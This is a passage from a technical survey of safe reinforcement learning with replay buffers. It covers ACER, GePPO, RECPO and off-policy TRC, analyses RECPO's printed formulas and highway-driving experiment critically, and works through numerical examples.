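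The critic learns from a target called Retrace, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2016:

Q_ret(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) + γ min(1, w_{t+1}) × [Q_ret(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

The target is the reward plus the critic's discounted value for the next state, plus a correction for how much better or worse the rest of the stored drive went than the critic predicted. The correction is scaled down if the current policy would be unlikely to act that way. Suppose the reward is 1, the next state's value is 40, the rest of the drive went 5 better than predicted, and γ = 0.99. If the next action has a weight of 3, the formula caps it at 1 and the target is 45.6. If the weight is 0.2, the target is 41.6. Because each weight is capped at 1, the product of the weights over many steps cannot explode. Munos and colleagues proved that, for problems with finitely many states, the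 estimates converge to the current policy's values, whatever policy collected the data.

ACER also limits how fast the policy moves. TRPO and CPO keep each new policy close to the one just before it. ACER instead keeps a running average of the policy network's parameters and holds the policy close to that:

θ_avg ← αθ_avg + (1 − α)θ

With α = 0.99, the average reaches back over roughly the last 100 updates. Let g be the proposed change in the network's outputs and k the direction in which the KL divergence from the average policy grows fastest. ACER replaces g with

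g − max(0, (kᵀg − δ)/‖k‖²) k

If g = (3, 4), k = (2, 0) and δ = 1, the result is (0.5, 4). The step away from the average shrinks, and the rest of the update is unchanged. This calculation takes much less computation than TRPO's because it needs no products with the matrix H. The method limits each step but not the total distance, so it does not guarantee that the policy stays within a fixed region.

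Wang and colleagues tested ACER on 57 Atari games, with zero, one, four or eight replay updates for each update on fresh data. With the trust region, more replay gave a higher median score for the same number of game steps, although the gains diminished. With enough replay, ACER matched the best action-value agents of the time.

They also ran six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid with 21 motors stand up. ACER clearly beat both an on-policy method and a replay method that capped the weight of a stretch of steps at 5. The curves show the best five of 30 hyperparameter settings, so they reflect a well-tuned learner. Removing Retrace or the trust region clearly reduced performance. Removing ACER's cap and its correction made no difference for a swimming fish or a two-legged walker, but without them the humanoid only knelt instead of standing up, probably because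 weights vary more when an action has more dimensions.

### Trust regions with a short buffer

A simpler approach is to keep so little old data that it needs hardly any correction. In *On-Policy Trust Region Policy Optimisation with Replay Buffers*, Kangin and Pugeault (2019) store the data from the last three policies and train on all of it without importance weights. They assume that the trust region keeps the three policies similar enough to treat the old actions as if the latest policy had chosen them.

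If the three policies overtake the truck with probabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the buffer's average cost is about 2.43, while the latest policy's true cost is 2.6. This error is small, but it would grow with every older policy in the buffer.

Using one value network for all three policies adds another error. Kangin and Pugeault show that the error in an advantage estimate is a weighted sum of the differences between each policy's own values and the shared ones. With their settings, a constant difference of 1 in the values changes a long-run advantage estimate by about 0.75. The error disappears if the policies are identical.

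The experiments trained simulated robots for a million steps, with three runs per task. In most tasks, a buffer holding data from three policies did better than a buffer holding data from one, and the largest gain was on a humanoid learning to stand up. The method also beat TRPO and other on-policy methods on most tasks. That comparison is weaker evidence for replay, because the method also learns how much to randomise its actions, and this change alone improved performance on most tasks. The results are learning curves, which do not give a reliable estimate of how much data the method saves.

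### How old the data may be

Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, put the cost of age into a bound. Suppose the buffer holds data from the last M policies, and the algorithm gives the policy from i updates ago a share ν_i of the total. For any new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π_k) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_i ν_i E[w_i A^{π_k}(s, a)] − 2γε/(1 − γ)² × Σ_i ν_i E[D_TV(π′, π_{k−i})]

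Here w_i is π′(a|s)/π_{k−i}(a|s), and each average is over the states and actions of the policy that supplied the data. As before, ε is the largest average advantage of π′ in any state. With M = 1, this is the bound behind CPO. The weights correct for the mismatch in actions, and the penalty covers the worst-case error from the mismatch in states. The advantages must still be those of the current policy, so the algorithm re-estimates them for old data using capped weights, much as in Retrace.

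The bound sets no limit on the age of the data. Age matters only because the policy changes, so old data are nearly as good as new when the policy has hardly changed. If each update moves the policy by at most h in total variation, the new policy can be up to (i + 1)h away from the one that acted i updates ago. If the buffer holds equal amounts of data from each of the last M policies, the average distance is up to (M + 1)h/2. To keep the same worst-case loss as an on-policy method, each update must therefore be smaller by a factor of (M + 1)/2, which is 2.5 for four policies. A buffer of a million steps, filled 2,000 steps at a time, holds data from 500 policies and would need updates about 250 times smaller.

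Reuse is still worthwhile because the algorithm can update more often. Suppose a reliable update needs B small batches. An on-policy method waits for all B, while a method with a buffer can update after each one. If it gives the last B batches equal weight, the policy can in theory move 2B/(B + 1) times as far for the same amount of new data. This factor is 1.33 for B = 2 and stays below 2 however large B is, although unequal weights can improve on it a little.

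Queeney and colleagues built their method, GePPO, on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy method. PPO replaces the trust region with clipping, which removes any incentive to push an action's probability ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This fails for old data because the ratio may already be far outside the range. A stored overtake with a ratio of 3, for example, has no effect on the update if its advantage is positive. GePPO centres the range on the current ratio. If the range extends 0.1 either side, the ratio can move between 2.9 and 3.1, and the probability of overtaking between 0.58 and 0.62. GePPO also lowers the learning rate when the policy moves too far in one update.

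The experiments compared GePPO with PPO on six simulated robots, with five runs of a million steps each. The last column shows how many steps GePPO needed to reach PPO's final return.

| Robot | PPO, final return | GePPO, final return | Steps GePPO needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 136 | 195 | 230,000 |
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,450 | 410,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,223 | 3,903 | 540,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,041 | 3,502 | 630,000 |
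| Ant | 1,227 | 1,576 | 790,000 |
| Humanoid | 972 | 1,345 | 850,000 |

GePPO needed between 15% and 77% less data than PPO. The savings were smallest on the ant and the humanoid, the most complex robots in the set. PPO with the same adaptive learning rate still fell short of GePPO, so much of the gain came from reusing data. Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that the constant in their penalty, which also appears in CPO's bound, may be too large to give a practical guarantee.

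### Results from 2025 and 2026

Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* that reuse can reduce the number of drives needed to bring the squared length of the policy gradient below a threshold. Halving the threshold quadruples the number of fresh drives that a standard on-policy method needs, but only doubles the number, apart from logarithmic factors, if the algorithm reuses every past drive. Reusing a fixed window of recent rounds divides the on-policy number by roughly the length of the window. The proof assumes that the variance of the weights stays bounded, which may not hold when drives are long or the old policies are far from the current one.

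They also analyse a bias that remains even when the weights are exact. The current policy depends on the stored data because it learned from them. Suppose one early overtake earned 70 when overtakes average 50, and the update then raised the probability of overtaking from 0.2 to 0.3. When the algorithm reuses that drive, it gives the lucky return a weight of 1.5. An unlucky overtake would have lowered the probability and received a weight below 1. The weighted average therefore tends to overestimate the return.

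The most careful test of practical methods is in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* by Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026). They started from tuned PPO settings and changed little except the data, adding samples from the last two, four or eight rounds. They did not re-estimate old advantages, so their bound includes an extra penalty that grows with the distance between the current policy and the older ones in the window. The next update cannot reduce this penalty, because those policies are already fixed.

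They compared two kinds of weight. One divides by the action's probability under the policy that took it, as in the methods above. The other, the balance heuristic, divides by the action's average probability under all the policies in the window. For the mixed buffer of 200 truck encounters, that average is 0.4 for overtaking, so an overtake gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 instead of 3. Staying gets 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. The estimated cost is (80 × 1.5 × 4 + 120 × 0.67 × 0.5) / 200 = 2.6, which is correct. At the start of an update, these weights cannot exceed the number of policies in the window. However, fresh data no longer start with a weight of 1, so PPO may clip some of them immediately. Neither kind was consistently better.

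The table gives average final returns over ten runs with the ordinary weights. The methods that reused old data made more updates per round, in proportion to the size of the window. The last column is a control in which PPO used only fresh data and made four times its usual number of passes over it.

| Task | PPO | Window of 2 | Window of 4 | Window of 8 | PPO, four times the passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
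| Reacher | −4.35 | −4.29 | −4.25 | −4.15 | −6.76 |
| Walker2d | 2,430 | 3,350 | 3,740 | 3,650 | 682 |
| Hopper | 2,530 | 3,240 | 3,220 | 2,130 | 1,190 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,330 | 5,560 | 5,960 | 5,870 | 4,840 |

A window of four rounds helped on every task. The control did far worse on three of the four tasks, so extra updates alone do not explain the gain. On Hopper, a window of eight rounds hurt performance. Each batch of 64 samples then contained only eight fresh ones, and the algorithm made 2,560 updates per round instead of 320. When the researchers enlarged the batches and kept the number of updates fixed, the same window gave 2,750, slightly better than PPO.

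The gains were mainly in the final return. Learning was consistently faster only on Reacher and an ant robot. This weakens the argument that replay prevents accidents by shortening training. A better final policy prevents accidents during training only if the designer stops training early, once the car drives as well as it would have without replay.

### What changes with a cost limit

The derivation by Queeney and colleagues works for any signal that adds up over a drive. With the signs reversed, it gives an upper limit on the next policy's cost, which is the sum of the current policy's cost, a weighted average of cost advantages, and a penalty for the distance to each policy in the buffer. Old data can help estimate the advantages. The current policy's cost is harder to estimate, a problem that doesn't arise for the reward.

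To improve the return, an algorithm only needs to know which actions are better than others. If it underestimates every return behind the truck by 10, overtaking still looks better than staying by the same margin, and the update is unchanged. Errors that change the ranking can make the policy worse, but they mainly waste time, because the next drives show that the return has not risen. A cost limit is a fixed number, so the level of the cost estimate matters as well. Underestimating every cost by the same amount leaves the cost advantages unchanged, but it can make an unsafe policy look safe, as the mixed buffer did. The next drives would reveal this error too, but the car would be following an unsafe policy during them.

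Capping the weights produces this error. With c = 2 and no correction term, the estimated cost in the truck example is 0.2 × 2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.8, which is under the limit of 2, although the true cost is 2.6. When costs are never negative, reducing a weight can only reduce the expected estimate, so any bias from a plain cap makes the policy look safer than it is. ACER's correction term would restore the missing 0.8, but only if the cost critic correctly predicted a cost of 4 for overtaking. If it predicted 1, the estimate would be 2.0 and the policy would appear to be just within the limit.

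The bias towards good luck is dangerous for the same reason. An overtake that happened to avoid a collision makes the estimated cost of overtaking too low. The policy then overtakes more often, and the same lucky drive counts for more in the next cost estimate.

Wang and colleagues similarly distinguished improving a policy from evaluating it. For continuous actions, they updated the policy with a variant of Retrace that leaves out the capped weights, because it learned faster. They trained the critic with the original Retrace, since the variant is unsafe for evaluation unless the old and current policies are close. The same concern applies to checking a cost limit, which is a form of evaluation.

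A designer could therefore use old drives to estimate the gradients and only the latest drives to estimate the current cost. The cost estimate would have no bias from old data, but it would be as noisy as CPO's. Each round would still need enough new drives to distinguish a cost of 1.8 from one of 2.6, however much old data the buffer held.

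## Adding a replay buffer to CPO: the RECPO algorithm

Replay Buffer Constrained Policy Optimization (RECPO) combines CPO with a store of recent drives. Zhao and colleagues, at Jilin University and the University of Tokyo, published it in June 2024 and tested it on simulated highway driving. They added the buffer because CPO makes poor use of past data, and because a policy that learns only from its latest drives may forget how to handle situations it no longer meets. RECPO uses old drives for the whole update, including the estimate of the current policy's cost.

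### What RECPO stores and reuses

RECPO has a policy network, a value network for reward and a value network for cost. In each training epoch, the car drives for up to 3,200 steps, and then the algorithm updates the networks. For every step, the algorithm stores the state, action, next state, reward, cost and a flag for whether the car has finished the road. It also stores the probability of the action under the policy at that step, which it needs to calculate the importance weights.

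The buffer holds 20,480 steps, or 6.4 full epochs. If it discards the oldest steps first, all its data come from the last few versions of the policy. This is a small buffer for a replay method; the off-policy baseline in the same experiment had a buffer of a million steps.

The text and the pseudocode differ on how RECPO mixes old and new data. In the text, the training batch consists of all the fresh steps plus a random sample from the buffer. In the pseudocode, the fresh steps go into the buffer and the algorithm draws the whole batch from there. With a full buffer and uniform sampling, only about 16% of that batch would be fresh. The paper gives neither the size of the sample nor the number of updates per epoch.

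The two value networks learn by minimising the squared difference between their predictions and the returns and costs recorded on the drives. This loss has no importance weights, so the networks learn an average over all the policies in the buffer. For the truck encounters, the cost network would learn 1.9 from the mixed buffer, although the current policy's cost is 2.6. Kangin and Pugeault accepted the same kind of error, which stays small while the policies are similar.

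### The weight on old data

Zhao and colleagues first define the importance weight in the usual way, as a ratio of probabilities. For the update, they replace both probabilities with their logarithms:

w = log P_now(a|s) / log P_old(a|s)

The logarithms are meant to prevent underflow, where a computer rounds a very small number to zero. But a quotient of logarithms does not equal a ratio of probabilities. The usual remedy is to subtract the old logarithm from the new one and take the exponential of the result, which gives the exact ratio. The CPO code in OmniSafe (2023) does this. A programmer who forgot the exponential would get a third set of weights, which are zero for fresh data.

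| Change in the action's probability | Correct weight | Quotient of logarithms, as printed | Difference of logarithms, no exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.5 (fresh data) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.32 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 (overtaking the truck) | 3 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 to 0.4 (staying behind it) | 0.5 | 4.11 | −0.69 |

The printed weight changes in the wrong direction. It falls when an action becomes more likely and rises when the action becomes less likely.

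RECPO multiplies the advantage by this weight:

A(s_t, a_t) = Σ_l (γλ)^l δ_{t+l} × w

Here δ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The parameter λ = 0.97 controls how quickly later steps lose influence. The cost advantage has the same form. The algorithm then uses the weighted advantages to compute the gradients g and b.

With the correct ratio, this calculation gives the right gradients for the truck example, even from the 100 old encounters alone. With the printed weight, both gradients are about five times too large. An inflated cost gradient makes the limit look easier to reach than it is. In the two-parameter example with c = +0.30, this error would make a wholly unsafe trust region appear partly safe. The algorithm would calculate that a step of −0.06 in the first parameter removes the whole violation, but 0.24 would remain.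 With the difference of logarithms, both gradients would have the wrong sign, and overtaking would appear to reduce the cost.

The printed formula is even less stable for continuous actions such as a target speed, because the policy gives each action a probability density, which can be greater than 1. A normal distribution has a density above 1 at its centre if its standard deviation is below about 0.4, which is likely here because RECPO's actions range from 0 to 1. The logarithm of the density changes sign at 1. If the density rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the printed weight is −0.90 instead of the correct 1.22. If it rises from 1.01 to 1.1, the printed weight is 9.6 instead of 1.09.

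RECPO did learn to drive, so its code probably used the correct ratio. Readers can't check this, because the paper's availability statement offers the data on request but doesn't mention code. Even with the correct ratio, RECPO doesn't correct for the state mismatch and relies on the short buffer to keep the mismatch small.

### Choosing the step

RECPO chooses among CPO's three cases: a trust region that is wholly safe, partly safe or wholly unsafe. It estimates the current violation ĉ from the sampled drives and computes

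B = δ − ĉ²/(bᵀH⁻¹b)

As in CPO, a positive B means that the region is partly safe, and otherwise the sign of ĉ decides.

The same test appears in the appendix of the CPO paper by Achiam and colleagues, but there δ limits xᵀHx, so it equals twice the KL limit. RECPO's recovery step uses the factor 2δ from that paper's main text, where δ is the KL limit itself. With that meaning, the test should start from 2δ, as it does in OmniSafe.

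The missing factor of 2 makes the trust region look smaller than it is. In the two-parameter example, its radius is 0.2, but the printed test treats it as 0.14. A policy with a violation of +0.17 could return to the limit in one step and use the rest of the step to improve its reward, but RECPO would ignore reward and take the recovery step. At −0.17, RECPO would treat the whole region as safe and drop the cost constraint. If the reward gradient pointed in the same direction as the cost gradient, the full step would take the policy 0.03 over the limit.

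Two other misprints would have larger effects. In the formula for a wholly safe region, the factor that sets the step length is inverted, so the step in the example would have a length of at least 177 instead of 0.2, which would destroy the policy in a single update. The pseudocode also adds the cost limit to the measured cost, whereas the text subtracts it. Since costs are never negative, the sum would always be positive and RECPO would treat every policy as unsafe.

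The code that produced the results must therefore differ from at least some of the printed formulas. The experiment can still be informative, but it tests an algorithm that the paper doesn't fully specify, so anyone reproducing it must guess which formulas to correct.

### Does CPO's guarantee still hold?

Zhao and colleagues write that RECPO "maintains the safety assurances provided by CPO". They don't prove this, and CPO's proof doesn't cover RECPO because that proof relies on the current policy's states, exact cost advantages and exact expected cost. RECPO replaces all three with estimates from a mixture of policies.

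The most serious problem is that RECPO estimates the expected cost, ĉ, from the sampled drives without importance weights. Suppose the car's probability of overtaking the truck has risen by 0.02 per epoch over six epochs, from 0.34 to 0.44. The current policy's expected cost is 2.04, just over the limit of 2. But the average expected cost over the six epochs is 1.87, so RECPO would treat the policy as still below the limit.

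When the cost is falling, ĉ is too high and the algorithm is too cautious. This was probably usual in the highway experiment, where the cost fell for much of the training. The risk is greater later, when a policy close to the limit starts to drive faster.

RECPO could have used a cost version of the bound by Queeney and colleagues. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the state mismatch directly by adapting the trust region so that the states the current policy visits stay close to those in the buffer. Its constraint is also stricter than a limit on average cost, because it applies to the average over the worst drives. The method derives an upper bound on this average from old data, assuming a normal distribution.

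### The highway experiment

Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They built a three-lane highway with lanes 3.5 m wide and used a straight 1 km stretch. They placed 24 vehicles, three every 50 m. Each had a target speed of 25 m/s, varied randomly by up to 5 m/s, and some changed lanes at random when it was safe. The learning car had to stay between 17 and 30 m/s and could observe vehicles up to 50 m away.

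The cost and reward had the following terms.

| Event | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or illegal lane change | 45 | |
| Leaving the road | 50 | |
| Driving below 17 m/s | 5 × the shortfall as a fraction of 17 m/s | |
| Vehicle ahead closer than 30 m | 5 | |
| Speed between 17 and 30 m/s | | 0 to 2, rising with speed |
| Speed outside this range | | −2 |
| Acceleration up to 3 m/s² | | 1 to 0, falling as acceleration rises |
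| Acceleration above 3 m/s² | | minus a tenth of the acceleration, at most −1 |
| Reaching the end of the road safely | | 50 |

The reward also subtracts the full cost. In one step the car can earn at most 3 for speed and comfort, but it loses 5 if it follows too closely, so even a learner with no cost limit would have good reason to keep its distance. Zhao and colleagues don't report the cost limit and didn't train an unconstrained version of the method on the same reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the safe driving comes from the constraint and how much from the penalty.

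The comfort term is flawed as printed because it uses signed acceleration. Hard braking counts as negative acceleration and so earns the full comfort reward.

The constraint applies to the discounted cost from the start of the drive, which depends very little on anything after the first second or two. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the discount factor is 0.9, compared with 0.995 in the original CPO experiments. A cost one second ahead therefore counts for 12% of its value, and a cost three seconds ahead for 0.2%. A collision after three seconds adds only 0.08 to the discounted cost, while following too closely in the first step adds 5. The low discount factor makes CPO's worst-case bound much tighter. With δ = 0.01, the possible excess falls from about 5,600 to about 13 times ε_C, but the bound applies only to this discounted cost, to which later events contribute little.

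A training drive lasted at most 100 steps, which is five seconds. Even at 30 m/s, the car would cover only 150 m, so it could not reach the end of the 1 km stretch and earn the reward of 50. At 27.5 m/s, it would gain about 12.5 m on traffic moving at 25 m/s, but the rows of vehicles were 50 m apart. Either the drives were longer than the paper states, or the car had little need to overtake.

RECPO and CPO used the same settings. Their networks had 31 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 units, and the learning rate fell from 0.001 to zero. The other two baselines were Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) and a rule-based driver. DDPG is an off-policy method from 2015 with a replay buffer but no cost limit, and its hidden layers had 400 and 300 units. The rule-based driver combined the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets the speed according to the vehicle ahead, with MOBIL, a rule for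 changing lanes.

### How much faster RECPO learned

RECPO's reward rose quickly between epochs 300 and 500 and was close to its final level by about epoch 1,500. CPO's reward rose very slowly until epoch 2,000 and began to climb rapidly around epoch 2,300. At 3,200 steps per epoch, RECPO took up to 4.8 million steps, or 67 hours of simulated driving, to come close to convergence, while CPO took up to 7.4 million steps to begin its rapid climb.

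RECPO's cost fell rapidly from around epoch 500, and both methods had reached a low cost by epoch 2,500. RECPO's success rate rose much faster than CPO's and eventually reached 100%. These curves suggest that RECPO had fewer accidents during training than CPO, which is the main safety argument for replay. The paper doesn't report the total number of collisions, which would have tested this directly.

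Zhao and colleagues add that no dangerous behaviour is possible once the cost is below 15. If the cost is a plain sum, this is true of a single drive, because one collision adds 45. It is not true of an average over several drives, which would be exactly 15 if one drive in three had a collision and the others had no cost.

RECPO learns surprisingly fast compared with CPO. In the researchers' own comparison, RECPO reached by epoch 300 the stage that CPO reached at epoch 2,300, a saving of 87%. GePPO, which had exact ratios and a theory for its buffer, saved at most 77%.

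Several things other than replay could have widened the gap. CPO may have been stuck on a plateau that a different random seed would have avoided, and the paper doesn't give the number of seeds. RECPO may also have made more updates per epoch. CPO had at most 3,200 fresh steps for each estimate, compared with the 50,000 to 100,000 used by Achiam and colleagues, so its estimates of cost and of both gradients would have been very noisy. RECPO could draw on a buffer more than six times as large as CPO's batch, so part of its advantage may come from less noise. That would be a benefit of replay, but the experiment can't separate it from the other explanations. Testing RECPO without importance weights would have shown whether the weights helped, and giving CPO extra updates would have shown whether the old data helped.

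### How the trained cars drove

After training, the researchers tested all four drivers in the same scenario.

| Measure | Rule-based driver | CPO | RECPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 24.81 | 27.28 | 27.52 | 44.57 |
| Standard deviation of speed | 5.95 | 1.73 | 0.88 | 19.41 |
| Average acceleration (m/s²) | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 3.14 |
| Standard deviation of acceleration | 3.25 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
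| Average jerk (m/s³) | −0.171 | −0.058 | −0.098 | −0.7 |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Times the safe distance was broken | 48 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average distance to vehicle ahead (m) | 17.73 | 48.53 | 58.85 | 32.35 |

RECPO and CPO drove almost equally well. RECPO was 0.24 m/s faster, held a steadier speed and left about 10 m more space. Both finished every test and never broke the safe distance, so these two measures don't support Zhao and colleagues' claim that RECPO is safer than CPO. The zero-collision rate they highlight doesn't set RECPO apart either, because CPO and the rule-based driver had the same success rate.

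CPO achieved this result before its training had converged, at about 3,000 epochs out of a maximum of 5,000. A fully trained CPO might have driven as well as RECPO or better, so the results are stronger evidence that RECPO learns faster than that its final policy is better.

The paper doesn't give the number of test drives. DDPG's success rate of 4% would fit one success in 25 drives, or four in 100. If there were 25, a car that crashes in 11% of its drives would still have a 5% chance of finishing them all without a crash. If there were 100, a car that crashes in 3% of its drives would have about the same chance. The traffic may also have been easy. RECPO's average distance to the vehicle ahead was greater than the 50 m it could observe, so it probably had an open lane much of the time. Both learned drivers averaged fewer than two lane changes per test, made when the gap ahead had shrunk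 to about 33 m.

Two of the comfort measures reveal little, because positive and negative values cancel out. Average acceleration depends only on the first and last speeds and the duration of the drive, so a car that alternates between hard braking and hard acceleration can average zero. Average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, has the same problem. The standard deviation of acceleration is more useful, and it shows that RECPO drove slightly more smoothly than CPO and far more smoothly than the rule-based driver. The text and tables disagree in places. CPO's average acceleration is 1.21 in the text but 0.21 in the tables, and RECPO's standard deviation of acceleration is 0.88 in the text but 0.75 in the tables. The statement in the text that DDPG completed no drives also conflicts with the tables.

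The other two baselines are weak. Zhao and colleagues present DDPG as a current advanced strategy, but they cite the original 2015 paper and acknowledge that they used its settings without tuning them for their more complex scenario. DDPG's average speed of 44.57 m/s, almost 50% above the limit, suggests that it never learned the task, so its failure is little evidence about off-policy learning. The rule-based driver came within the 30 m safe distance 48 times, but the learned drivers had been trained with a penalty for doing so. Setting a longer following distance for the rule-based driver might have prevented most of these violations.

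The experiment also lacked an off-policy method with a safety constraint. The trust-region method in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning* already existed and would have been a natural choice. It was tested on simulated robots, Safety Gym and real robots, and it reached high returns with less data than earlier methods. The comparison with CPO can show only that replay may help, while a comparison with this method could have shown whether RECPO is a good way to combine replay with a cost limit.

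### The claims about forgetting and rare events

Zhao and colleagues also claim that RECPO reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Their evidence is that the value networks' error jumped sharply late in training for both methods, but much less for RECPO. They acknowledge that the jumps could have come from forgetting or from situations the car had never met.

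A simpler explanation for the smaller jump is that the networks may have already trained on much of RECPO's data in each epoch, so their error on it should be lower whether or not they forget anything. The buffer's size also limits what it can preserve. If the oldest data leave first, nothing from epoch 500 remains by epoch 510. A direct test of forgetting would return the car to an early situation later in training and measure how well it copes. The researchers had already divided highway driving into four situations: an open road, a vehicle ahead that slows suddenly, a single free lane for overtaking, and traffic blocking every lane. They didn't report results for each one.

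The claim about rare events is more plausible, but the benefit is limited. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs in one drive out of 1,000. A fresh batch of 32 drives has a 3% chance of containing it, while a full buffer of about 205 drives has a 19% chance. The algorithm can train on the event several times before it leaves the buffer, but after that it can't train on such an event until another one occurs.

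### Limits and later work

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested only a three-lane highway in normal conditions, with no ramps, lane-specific speed limits or emergency use of the hard shoulder. The car also received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, whereas real sensors are noisy and sometimes fail. They planned to try more complex networks, such as transformers, or to split the decisions into several levels.

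No replication or direct successor of RECPO appears to have been published by December 2026. Members of the group have worked on related problems at road intersections, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), a paper by other researchers, cites two examples. One coordinates vehicles using an augmented Lagrangian, which combines an adjustable weight on the constraint with an extra penalty for violating it. The other uses a constrained decision transformer to control several vehicles at once.

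## Keeping the policy close to a reference policy

CPO and RECPO centre the trust region on the current policy, which limits the size of each update but not the total distance from older policies. With a KL limit of 0.01, six updates in the same direction can raise the car's probability of overtaking the truck from 0.2 to 0.6, and a replay buffer may then hold drives from every policy in between. The further the next policy is from the policies that produced those drives, the less reliably the drives predict its cost. Researchers have therefore tried other reference policies and other distance measures.

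### The policies that filled the buffer

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) presents off-policy TRC, which takes smaller steps when the current policy has moved away from the policies that collected the data in the replay buffer. It extends an on-policy method, TRC, which Kim and Oh described in *TRC* (2023, first published in a journal in 2022).

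Both methods limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the cost, which is the average cost of the worst drives. The risk level α sets the share of drives that count as the worst. At α = 0.125, the CVaR is the average cost of the eighth of drives with the highest costs.

An expected-cost limit of 2 allows a car that tailgates in one drive out of five, at a cost of 10, and otherwise stays back at no cost. Its CVaR, the average cost over the costliest eighth of drives, is 10 because the car tailgates in all of those drives. If careful overtaking costs 2 in every drive, its expected cost and CVaR are both 2. A CVaR limit of 2 therefore allows careful overtaking but rules out the occasional tailgating.

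Rare, costly drives are hard to average directly because a batch contains few of them. Kim and Oh instead assume that the total cost of a drive follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which gives

CVaR = mean + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α] × standard deviation

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At α = 0.125, the factor in front of the standard deviation is 1.65. The 95th percentile of a Gaussian is also 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, so if the assumption holds, a policy that meets the limit keeps 95% of its drives under it. At α = 1, the factor is zero and the limit applies to the expected cost, as in CPO.

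Collision costs are rarely Gaussian, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate the CVaR. For the gambling car, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the formula gives 8.6, while the true CVaR is 10. For a car that incurs a cost of 100 in one drive out of 100 and no cost otherwise, it gives 17.4, while the true CVaR is 8. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) uses the more neutral name "mean-std" constraint for the same formula.

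To predict the average cost of a candidate policy π′, off-policy TRC combines fresh and stored data:

J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E_μ[π′(a|s)/μ(a|s) × A_C^π(s, a)]

The current policy's cost, J_C(π), comes only from the latest drives, while the predicted change comes from the buffer, where μ is the behaviour policy. Suppose the buffer holds only truck encounters from the old policy, which overtook with probability 0.2, and the candidate would overtake with probability 0.5. The weights are 2.5 for overtaking and 0.625 for staying behind, so the predicted change is 0.2 × 2.5 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.625 × (−2.1) = −0.35. The latest drives give a current cost of 2.6, so the predicted cost is 2.6 − 0.35 = 2.25, which is correct. RECPO also takes the current cost from the buffer, so it would start from 1.2 and predict 0.85.

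A second surrogate predicts the average squared cost, and the algorithm uses both averages to compute the standard deviation.

These surrogates still average over the states in the buffer, so the state mismatch remains. Kim and Oh prove that the error in the average cost is at most

4γε_C/(1 − γ)² × D(μ, π′) × D(π, π′)

Here D is the largest total variation between two policies in any state, and ε_C is the largest absolute cost advantage. Because the bound multiplies the two distances, an old buffer does little harm if the next policy is very close to the current one. Policy updates can be larger when the buffer is recent.

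The trust region applies this principle. Let K be the average KL divergence between the buffer's policies and the current policy, KL(μ‖π). The next policy must satisfy

KL(π‖π′) ≤ δ + K/2 − √(K(δ + K/4))

The right-hand side is δ when K is zero and about δ²/K when K is much larger than δ. The table uses δ = 0.001, the value in the experiments, and gives the result in terms of the truck example.

| Distance K from the buffer | Largest allowed KL divergence | Largest change in the probability of overtaking, from 0.6 |
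|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.00038 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.00008 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| 0.33 (all drives from the old policy) | 0.000003 | 0.001 |

Like CPO, the practical method leaves the error bound out of the cost constraint to avoid very small policy updates. It also averages the distance between policies over stored states instead of taking the maximum over all states. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, the algorithm reduces the CVaR regardless of reward.

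### Off-policy TRC in simulation and on a real robot

Kim and Oh trained two walking robots, with costs for tilting too far or sinking too low, and three robots that had to reach goals among hazards. They ran five seeds per task. For the simpler navigation robots, a point and a car, the algorithm updated the policy after every 1,000 new steps, using 5,000 steps drawn from a buffer of 50,000. The buffer therefore held data from the last 50 updates, compared with about six epochs in RECPO.

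Kim and Oh tested the method with α = 0.125 and with α = 1. They call the α = 1 version OffCPO. It is an off-policy form of CPO and appeared two years before RECPO. In every task, both versions had higher scores and fewer violations than CPO, on-policy TRC and, where Kim and Oh included them, two other methods with CVaR limits. The score is the total reward divided by one plus the number of violations, so violations lower it sharply. For example, a robot with a reward of 30 and two violations scores the same as one with a reward of 10 and none.

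The CVaR limit led to fewer violations than the expected-cost limit on three of the five simulated robots and about the same number on the other two. It also lowered the score on HalfCheetah, a stable two-legged runner.

Kim and Oh also trained on-policy TRC on data from the replay buffer as if the current policy had collected it. This variant had more constraint violations than off-policy TRC, which is direct evidence that using old data without correction can weaken a safety limit. However, the variant used the ordinary TRC update, so the comparison can't separate the effect of off-policy TRC's surrogates from that of its adaptive trust region.

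On the point robot, they varied the settings one at a time. The standard settings were a batch of 5,000 steps and a buffer of 50,000.

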